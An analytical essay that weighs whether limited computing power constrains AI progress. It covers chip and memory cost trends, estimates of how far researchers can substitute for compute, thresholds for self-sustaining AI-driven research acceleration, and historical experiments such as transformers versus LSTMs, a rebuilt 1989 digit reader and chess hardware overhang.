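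Lower precision, one of the one-off gains Dettmers described, does not by itself raise the newer estimate. That estimate is in bit-operations, in which one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as two on 8-bit numbers, so a chip that only halves its precision and doubles its speed scores no higher. Most of the 37-fold gain must therefore have come from something else, such as more transistors and circuits specialised for AI. Computing could also get somewhat cheaper without better technology, because most of the money goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin.

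All of these figures assume that the data always arrives in time, and Dettmers has much the better case on that point. The P100 could read about 0.73 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, and the GB300 reads about 8 × 10^12. That is 11 times as many for 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys only twice as much memory traffic but 37 times as much arithmetic. Memory speed has also lagged over longer periods. An older Epoch AI study found that the memory speed of AI chips doubled about every four years, while the speed of arithmetic on 16-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. At those rates, arithmetic speed improves about 20-fold in a decade and memory speed less than sixfold.

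Memory now also makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Digital Today gives the estimate as 63% for the last quarter of 2025, with a range of 54% to 73% when the uncertainty in every component is included. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference capacity that takes account of memory and communication between chips, because counting operations alone had become a poor guide to how well hardware runs a model.

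Chips could in theory become far more energy-efficient, but energy is a nearer limit in practice. Leading chips get about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and the H100 does up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations a second per watt, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is about 36 times as efficient as the H100, a gap that would close in just over ten years at that rate. Carlsmith calculated a thermodynamic limit for ordinary multiplying circuits that is several hundred thousand times the H100's efficiency. Engineers may never achieve most of that gain. Transistors in particular cannot keep shrinking for long, since some of their layers are already only a few atoms thick. Training compute that grows fivefold a year on chips that improve by 40% needs about 3.6 times as much energy each year, and power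 is already in short supply.

### The growth came mostly from spending

Dettmers's account of the past also has a gap. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute each year, developers must be increasing their spending about 3.4 to 3.8 times a year, ignoring any gain from running chips for longer. Better chips never came close to cancelling the exponential cost. On a logarithmic scale, they accounted for only a sixth to a quarter of the growth in compute. If chips stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, training compute would still grow more than threefold a year.

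This makes money a more serious constraint, and chips a less serious one, than Dettmers suggested. If spending rises 3.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion would be followed five years later by one that costs over $400 billion. According to the same Epoch AI page on AI finances, the capital spending of five of the largest technology companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Campbell Hutcheson, who studied Anthropic's expansion for Epoch AI, thought financing was still unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

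Plans for the largest sites suggest some slowing. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, capacity at the largest single site would grow a little over twofold a year, though developers can spread a training run over several sites, and someone may build a site larger than Hyperion. Construction on this scale would extend growth beyond the two years that Dettmers allowed.

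### The year after the forecast

Models have improved meaningfully since Google's Gemini, which Dettmers had suggested might mark a plateau. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect some of the evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In Anthropic's April 2026 comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

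Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, expected the systems arriving in 2026, Google's Ironwood and Nvidia's Rubin, to link together more memory and so make larger models practical to run. He also argued in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that even the first part of such a build-out could do as much training as all the older machines. Dettmers expected this kind of gain to run out by 2027, so the 2026 chips don't refute that prediction.

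Better models don't prove that scaling worked, either, because methods improved at the same time. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. The study attributes the fall to competition and better methods as well as better chips. Chips improve by 30% to 50% a year, which can explain only a small part of that fall.

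Scaling has also disappointed at least once. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) describes how Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4, but the resulting model "wasn't very good". OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025, and a month later Sam Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term". Lockwood, who spent that year supporting the training of a very large model, concludes that building ever larger machines for ever larger models isn't worth it. But developers can also use compute for experiments, for training by trial and error after the main run, or for letting a finished model think for longer, and a single failure in training a larger model is weak evidence about those uses.

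The premise that linear progress needs exponential resources holds up well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the relationship has stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. But the premise only describes the resources needed for each further step. To conclude that AGI is out of reach, Dettmers would also need to show that human-level ability is too many steps away. Equal steps on an index may also differ greatly in practical value, since a small improvement can let a system finish a job without help.

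### The claim about AGI

Dettmers's conclusion about AGI depends partly on his definition, which is broader than the one most people in the dispute use. For him, an AGI must do everything a person can, including physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He argues that robots will have limited effects because data from the physical world is expensive to collect, specialised machines already do the easily automated factory jobs, and automating many of the remaining tasks, such as stitching sleeves onto T-shirts, would earn too little to be worthwhile.

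This may be right, but it doesn't address whether a system could match people across cognitive tasks. A system could do all of a mathematician's or programmer's work and still fail his test because it cannot fold laundry. Some of his points also show only that automating a job would be unprofitable, not that no machine could do it.

Dettmers is enthusiastic about AI for desk work. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and that people who didn't use them would be left behind. He added that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his spoken notes.

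His other argument is that an AI as good as people could not keep improving itself indefinitely, because it would face the same rising costs as everyone else. He thinks it would fill gaps in what AI can do rather than extend the limits. Whether he is right depends on how far research effort can make up for a shortage of hardware, which economists have tried to measure.

### Substituting researchers for compute

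If computers are scarce, an AI laboratory can hire more people to choose experiments carefully, write more efficient programs and learn more from each result. Economists measure how easily researchers can replace compute by the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It is the percentage by which a firm that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a firm with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, since 2^2 = 4. A firm with σ = 0.5 will use only about 1.4 times as much, and one with σ = 0 will not change the ratio.

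The same number determines what happens when compute is fixed and the supply of researchers grows. The standard formula is

research input = (γ*K*^*r* + (1 − γ)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

where *K* is compute, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each and γ is one half. The table gives its research input, relative to the start, if it gets more researchers but no more compute.

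| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 |

Only if σ is below 1 does compute set a ceiling on research input that adding researchers cannot break. The height of that ceiling depends on both σ and γ, the weight on compute. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, adding researchers could still raise research input almost tenfold, an enormous change even though compute is strictly a bottleneck.

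This matters mainly because AI can now supply some of the labour. A company that could run 10,000 artificial researchers would either transform its research or find that most of them sat idle for lack of computing time.

### What the laboratories' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used headcounts, wages and the rental price of chips, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted strongly towards compute, and they did. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

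Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming that researchers need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, because results from small models may not carry over. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a leading training run. Chips got cheaper, but leading models grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. On this assumption the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

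The data cannot show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute in every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, even though they wanted to estimate the effect of that number. They acknowledge that their estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. An error in the ratio does no harm if it stays the same every year, but such a large disagreement gives little confidence that it did.

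The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements.

Dettmers's later work is a small example of ingenuity replacing computing power. With 32 GPUs and five researchers, he and his colleagues found a way to train a coding agent that needed little computing power. They gave a model working code, falsely told it that there was a bug, and kept the "repairs" it made as training examples. They generated 7,000 examples in 19 GPU-days. On that body of code, a model with 32 billion adjustable numbers trained on these examples matched the model that had produced them. But another company had already trained the model that produced the examples, so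 this result is weak evidence about work at the frontier, where no better model exists to learn from. Some improvements in method also seem to appear only at large scale.

### Could AI speed up its own development on fixed hardware?

The value of σ largely decides whether an "intelligence explosion" could happen through software alone. In such an explosion, better algorithms would let the same chips run more artificial researchers, who would find still better algorithms, and so on at an increasing rate. Whitfill and Wu write the speed of improvement as

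speed = constant × *A*^φ × (research input)^λ

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If compute and labour are good substitutes, an explosion requires φ + λ to be more than 1. If they are complements, fixed compute limits the research input and an explosion requires φ alone to be more than 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, for example, progress explodes when σ is 2.58 and fades when σ is close to zero. Whitfill and Wu find φ above 1 fairly implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion.

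Whitfill and Wu also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier result inconclusive and takes a route that avoids estimating σ. Cunningham and colleagues follow one improvement around the loop. A more capable model makes research more productive, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a more capable model. If the gain at the end is larger than the one at the start, progress accelerates without any growth in compute or human labour. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

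return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A tenfold increase in algorithmic efficiency adds 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about 6.5 points per natural-logarithm unit. The effect of capability on research must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

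For comparison, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16 points gained since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A factor of four over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have required a factor of about nine. They think even four is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the acceleration was not yet sustaining itself, though the effect seems to be growing.

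That conclusion is less secure than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. Using this figure in their formula, with the rest unchanged, roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they estimated. However, a doubling of productivity, the top of the range in a separate survey of technical workers by the evaluation group METR, comes to only 4% a point, below even the lower threshold. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold since coding agents arrived, which would raise the threshold again. Plausible figures fall on both sides of the threshold, so the calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for ruling out an acceleration.

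Even if such a loop starts, it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some kinds of efficiency have a low ceiling, so a program already using half of a chip's capacity can improve only by a factor of two. The unused capacity Fu describes has this kind of ceiling. Progress could therefore speed up while AI improves what is easy to check, then slow down when the remaining problems require large experiments or new data. AI might also get much better at AI research without improving as much at other work, in which case progress towards AGI would lag behind progress on AI benchmarks.

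Artificial researchers also need compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and on fixed hardware that compute has to come from other uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models part of this problem by separating two kinds of improvement, one that gets more AI research from each unit of compute and one that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. Because the tasks complement each other, doing more of the automated ones cannot fully make up for limits on the tasks that still need people. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it cannot settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

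Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compares what they achieve. Using AI labour would keep the cost down. A much cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

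## Experiments that separate better hardware from better methods

To separate the effect of better hardware from that of better methods, researchers can run present-day methods with as little compute as people had in the 1990s, or run old methods on modern machines, and see how much the results change. If new methods do well even with little compute, researchers in the 1990s mainly lacked ideas. If new methods outperform old ones only with a lot of compute, those researchers would have gained little from the new ideas without better machines.

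### Measuring a method in units of compute

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. If an old method needs 6 × 10^16 FLOP of training to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10^16, the gain is 3.

The gain from a better method may depend on how much compute is available. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calls an improvement scale-independent if it is worth, say, a factor of 2 at both 10^15 and 10^25 FLOP. A scale-dependent one might be worth a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. A scale-independent method from 2017 would have helped researchers in 1990 by the same factor, but a scale-dependent one might have been almost useless to them.

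### Old and new language models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured such gains for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models to predict the next piece of text in a sample of web pages and scored them by their loss, which is lower when the predictions are better.

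Researchers took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range made a difference of a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order made a difference of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input, made a difference of 1.17. Different schedules for slowing the learning down made less than 5% difference.

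Multiplying the separate gains from four such changes gives a predicted total of about 3.5 times, but undoing all four at once removed a gain of only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Totals calculated from separately measured improvements therefore tend to be too high.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can compare all the pieces of a passage directly. To match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. This figure includes the gain from the newer components, so all the tested changes together gave less than a tenfold gain at that size. At a lower target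 loss, the transformer's advantage grew to 29-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each type of network:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is the training compute, *A* is a constant, and 1.9 is the assumed minimum loss, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Halving the part of the loss above 1.9 therefore takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the transformer and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM.

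To explain the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading model in 2023. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text accounts for a further factor of 3.7. OpenAI researchers recommended in 2020 that most extra compute go into larger models, but DeepMind found in 2022 that the text should grow about as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from DeepMind's formula rather than measuring it by training models. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

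These factors multiply to about 3,360 in the paper's detailed calculation, though its abstract gives 6,930. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. That share could be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues counted "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought points to later studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute.

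The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the result involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might outperform the ones tested. The growth from 7.9 to 29 is more reliable evidence than any figure for 2023.

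### What transformers would have been worth in the 1990s

The compute available in the 1990s is close to what these experiments used, so estimating the gain for that period takes much less extrapolation. A mid-1990s workstation doing 10^8 operations a second would have performed about 2.6 × 10^14 in a month. On the fitted curves, a transformer trained with that much compute matches an LSTM trained with about four times as much. That gain is useful, but researchers could have got the same from using four workstations. The two curves meet near 10^13 FLOP. A research computer of the 1970s would have needed about four months to reach that, so a transformer would have had little or no advantage on it.

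This comparison is slightly unfair to the transformer, because the LSTM dates from 1997 and researchers before then used weaker methods. Even so, someone who had invented the transformer in 1990 would probably have seen only a modest improvement, which poor tuning could easily have hidden. Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that small tests can fail to reveal which methods will matter at large scale. Forethought adds that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Faster hardware can therefore help researchers recognize a good idea sooner, which supports Goertzel's claim that slow computers slowed the search for ideas.

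Better methods help even when compute is fixed. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that better methods would have given a 155-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 if every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold at the sizes developers actually used. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is about half the larger one, and nearly all of it comes from the transformer. But even a run of 10^18 FLOP depends on modern hardware, since a mid-1990s workstation would have needed about 300 years to complete it.

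Training data complicates the choice between hardware and methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of training, the newer text was worth a factor of 12 and the newer designs a factor of 3.7. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest change Gundlach and colleagues found. Patel and Han also suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models. They think better designs mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which would not have helped someone with a single workstation.

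Researchers in the 1990s could not have collected this text, because people had not yet written most of it. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) argues that the shortage of data was largely a result of weak hardware, since the web's vast supply of text required cheap computers in many homes. That is reasonable, but faster machines in AI laboratories alone would not have produced the web.

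### A digit reader from 1989

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a more direct test in 2022 by rebuilding a neural network from 1989. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained the original to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Karpathy believes it was the first practical application of a network trained end to end by backpropagation, the method still used today. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation of the time and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

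The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy substituted shrunken digits from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, or 4.09%, compared with 5% in the 1989 paper. He then kept the network about the same size and added modern methods:

| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 4.09% |
| Modern way of scoring mistakes during training | 4.38% |
| Also a modern method of adjusting the parameters | 3.59% |
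| Also training on images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Also dropout and a simpler activation function | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with seven times as many images | 2.74% |
| Modern methods with seven times as many images | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't just memorise the examples. Together the modern methods removed about 60% of the errors, and LeCun's computer could have run all of them, though training would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. This is good evidence that better ideas could have helped in 1989.

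However, Karpathy had little success with a few other modern techniques, including a miniature transformer for images, which did worse than the 1989 design. He notes that several important later inventions matter only in much larger networks. He concludes that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

Training on more data would also have taken more computer time. Karpathy correctly says that extra images would have improved the 1989 system without slowing it down in use, but his run with old methods and more data made 100 passes through 50,000 images. That is about 30 times as much training as the original, or roughly 90 days on the 1989 workstation. In a 1990 review quoted by MIT FutureTech, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that the speed limits of ordinary computers kept neural networks "relatively small".

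Karpathy also knew to try a handful of changes that had held up over three decades of research. Someone in 1989 would have had to find them among many that failed, and each trial would have taken up to 12 days.

### Chess on a home computer from 1994

Better software alone might have beaten the world chess champion several years before IBM's Deep Blue did. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, at a range of simulated computer speeds. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task and only lack the software.

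Stockfish reached Garry Kasparov's strength, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 million instructions a second. A 1994 personal computer with a 486 processor could run about 70 million. Deep Blue used 480 specially built chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997, and by Moravec's estimate it had over 40,000 times the computing power of that PC. Hippke compares Stockfish with the best PC programs of the time and puts the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

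Hippke simulated the slow machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine, but did not reduce its memory to that of a 1994 computer. He later cited other sources for the view that memory size makes very little difference to playing strength, so this probably doesn't explain the result. The modern program's advantage did shrink at the speeds of still older PCs, much as the transformer's advantage shrinks with less compute. Chess programs based on neural networks also lose more strength than Stockfish on slow machines. One needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000, not counting the compute used to train it.

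The reverse experiment runs an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so he could not tell how far behind it was. He then compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Over the same period, processors of similar price became only eight times faster. Hippke attributes 50% to 70% of the improvement in computer chess over those eight years to software and the rest to hardware. He had time to test only fast games.

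Chess favours clever software because the rules are simple and complete, and a program can save an enormous amount of work by skipping bad moves. But a language model has to learn and store a great deal about the world before it is useful. The most general AI systems so far are built on language models, so the language experiments are probably a better guide to AGI than the chess experiments.

Even in chess, slow machines would have delayed the search for better software. The Stockfish developers improve the program partly by playing new versions against old ones, and Hippke found that even a rough comparison takes at least 100 games. If each game lasted six hours, testing one change at tournament speed would have occupied a 1994 computer for 25 days. Shorter games would have reduced that time, but the developers would still have had to test many changes.

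### Transformers on very old computers

Hobbyists have recently run small transformers on machines decades older than the transformer. One such model, by a programmer known as gizmo64k, runs on the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. It takes about 60 seconds to produce each token, or piece of text, according to the project's description, quoted in Feedbagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*.

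Running a model on such a machine does not show that anyone could have trained it there. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, because the computer must also work out how to change each parameter, so the Commodore would need about three minutes for every token of training text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Here that means 500,000 tokens, which would take nearly three years. Training also usually needs more precise numbers and extra memory to store the changes to the parameters.

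A hobbyist has, however, trained a much smaller transformer on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. *ATTN/11* (dbrll, 2026) describes a model with 1,216 parameters that learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits. Training took five and a half minutes, and the program needed 19 kilobytes of memory. The transformer's basic mechanism therefore doesn't require modern hardware. But the task involves no knowledge of the world, and the model has about a millionth as many parameters as GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2019.

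The first version of the program would have taken about six and a half hours to train. The hobbyist cut this to minutes by setting a separate learning rate for each part of the network and writing the arithmetic code specifically for the machine. Before doing so, they tested the design on a modern computer with software that traced every intermediate value, and also used AI tools. A programmer in the 1970s would have had none of this help and would not have known that the design could work.

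### Machines that were already large enough

The opposite thought experiment is to keep the modern method and work out when a sufficiently powerful computer first existed. In *GPT-2*, the blogger dynomight estimates that training GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP. BlueGene/L, a supercomputer that IBM built for a United States nuclear weapons laboratory, could do 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s by November 2005. At that speed, the training run would have taken about 41 days. Programs rarely use a machine's full speed, and at 25% of it the run would have taken more than five months. That was still feasible more than a decade before OpenAI trained GPT-2.

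Larger models would have become affordable later. MIT FutureTech calculates that 10^26 FLOP, roughly what a leading model needs now, would have cost about $9 × 10^21 in present-day money in 1946, using copies of the ENIAC computer. That is some 70 million times the world's current annual output. The cost would have fallen to $12 billion by 2012, using the Titan supercomputer, and is about $105 million in 2026. The 2012 figure spreads the price of each Titan over seven years of use. Finishing within one year would have taken about 470 Titans, and building them would have cost some $46 billion, not adjusted for inflation. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* reports an Epoch AI simulation, which found that training on the scale of GPT-4 was possible with 2012 chips but would have been far more expensive.

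MIT FutureTech concludes that inefficient hardware was the main constraint on AI for 70 years, and that many of the essential ideas came early. Claude Shannon was predicting English text statistically in 1948, and Frank Rosenblatt invented a simple artificial neural network in 1957. The cost figures rule out a present-day language model in 1946, but they are much weaker evidence that hardware was the main constraint in 2005. A computer that existed that year could have trained GPT-2, but nobody had invented the transformer, and it isn't clear that anyone could have gathered the 40 gigabytes of web text that OpenAI used.

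Dynomight thinks that people would have built such a model earlier if they had known it would work. The United States could plan a Moon landing in 1961 because engineers understood the physics and knew what success would mean. In 2000, nobody knew how to improve language models, how much it would cost or how good the result might be. Progress came from small experiments. As compute got cheaper, more people could run them, and promising results attracted more researchers and money.

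That search needed far more computing than the final run. Suppose that working out how to train GPT-2 took 1,000 experiments, each using a hundredth of the compute of the final run. Together they would have used ten times as much compute as the final run, which would have taken the whole of BlueGene/L more than a year at full speed.

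## The record of computing power and AI progress

Before 2010, AI researchers mostly used as much computing power as a constant budget would buy. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), estimated the compute used to train 123 systems going back to the 1950s. They found that it doubled about every 20 months until around 2010. That is close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

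Growth then sped up sharply. Epoch AI estimates it at 4.4-fold a year since 2010, again mostly because of increased spending. For leading language models, the estimate is fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

| Year | System | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Perceptron, an early neural network | 7 × 10^5 |
| 1998 | LeNet-5, a reader of handwritten digits | 3 × 10^12 |
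| 2010 | A language model from Johns Hopkins University | 5 × 10^16 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Companies now seldom publish their training compute, but if the fivefold trend held, the largest runs of late 2026 used several times 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the main reason frontier training compute has grown since 2018 is probably that training clusters contain more chips.

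Computing power grew faster as neural networks began to succeed, partly because their success led companies to spend more on it. The timing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that slow computers had held AI back. The years just before spending rose are a better test of that view.

### Old ideas on new chips

The main ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition were over twenty years old. Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and by 1989 Yann LeCun was using it to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, was a much larger network of the same kind. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, its five best guesses did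 not include the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Training AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. A mid-1990s workstation doing 10^8 operations a second would have needed about 150 years. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

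Hinton later listed four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people in the 1980s. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had set the networks' starting values badly and used the wrong activation function. The last two reasons are missing ideas. In the AlexNet paper, the newer activation function made a small network learn about six times faster. That is a large gain for one change, but much smaller than the gain in hardware speed, since the two graphics cards were some 30,000 times as fast as the workstation. AlexNet also relied on dropout, which Hinton's group had only just invented, and its makers reported substantial overfitting without it.

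Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had come closer to isolating the effect of hardware in 2010. They used a graphics card to train a large but ordinary layered network with plain backpropagation on many distorted copies of handwritten digits. It misread 0.35% of the test digits, a record at the time. They presented the result as old methods plus fast hardware, and it is hard to identify any idea they used that researchers lacked in 1990. But recognizing digits is an easy problem, so the result doesn't show that old methods on fast hardware would have been enough to win the ImageNet contest.

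A computer powerful enough to train AlexNet had existed for years. ASCI Red, which Intel built for a United States nuclear weapons laboratory, passed 10^12 operations a second in the winter of 1996–97, so at full speed it could have done the training in about five days. But it cost tens of millions of dollars, and neural-network researchers, whose standing was low at the time, had little chance of using it for an experiment that might fail. They also didn't have ImageNet, which researchers assembled from web photographs and released in 2009. By 2012, the same experiment needed only two graphics cards, which cost about $500 each.

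### The amount of computing and the kind

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that can use more computation overtakes the careful design. He names two such methods, search and learning. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where AlexNet learned the visual features that earlier researchers had designed by hand.

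Sutton's view nearly reverses John McCarthy's, which was that heavy computation is a sign that the designers have failed to understand something. Sutton argues that trying to supply that understanding helped delay progress, and that cheaper computing was bound to expose this. But his lesson applies only to methods that keep improving with more compute, and researchers have to find those methods. LSTMs are also a general learning method, but Gundlach and colleagues found that they gain much less from extra compute than transformers do.

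Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave a different reading in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. An ordinary processor carries out a few streams of instructions quickly and devotes much of its area to handling branches in a program. Neural networks and video game graphics both need millions of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

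If Hooker is right, asking whether "faster computers" would have sped up AI is too vague, because the kind of hardware matters. Ordinary processors became hundreds of times faster between the mid-1980s and 2000, but neural networks did not become the dominant approach to AI. They needed cheap parallel arithmetic, and gamers paid for its development by buying graphics chips. Even with a better reputation, AI researchers probably could not have raised enough money to develop it themselves. Intel and others sold specialized neural-network chips around 1990, but the market was small and ordinary processors soon caught up.

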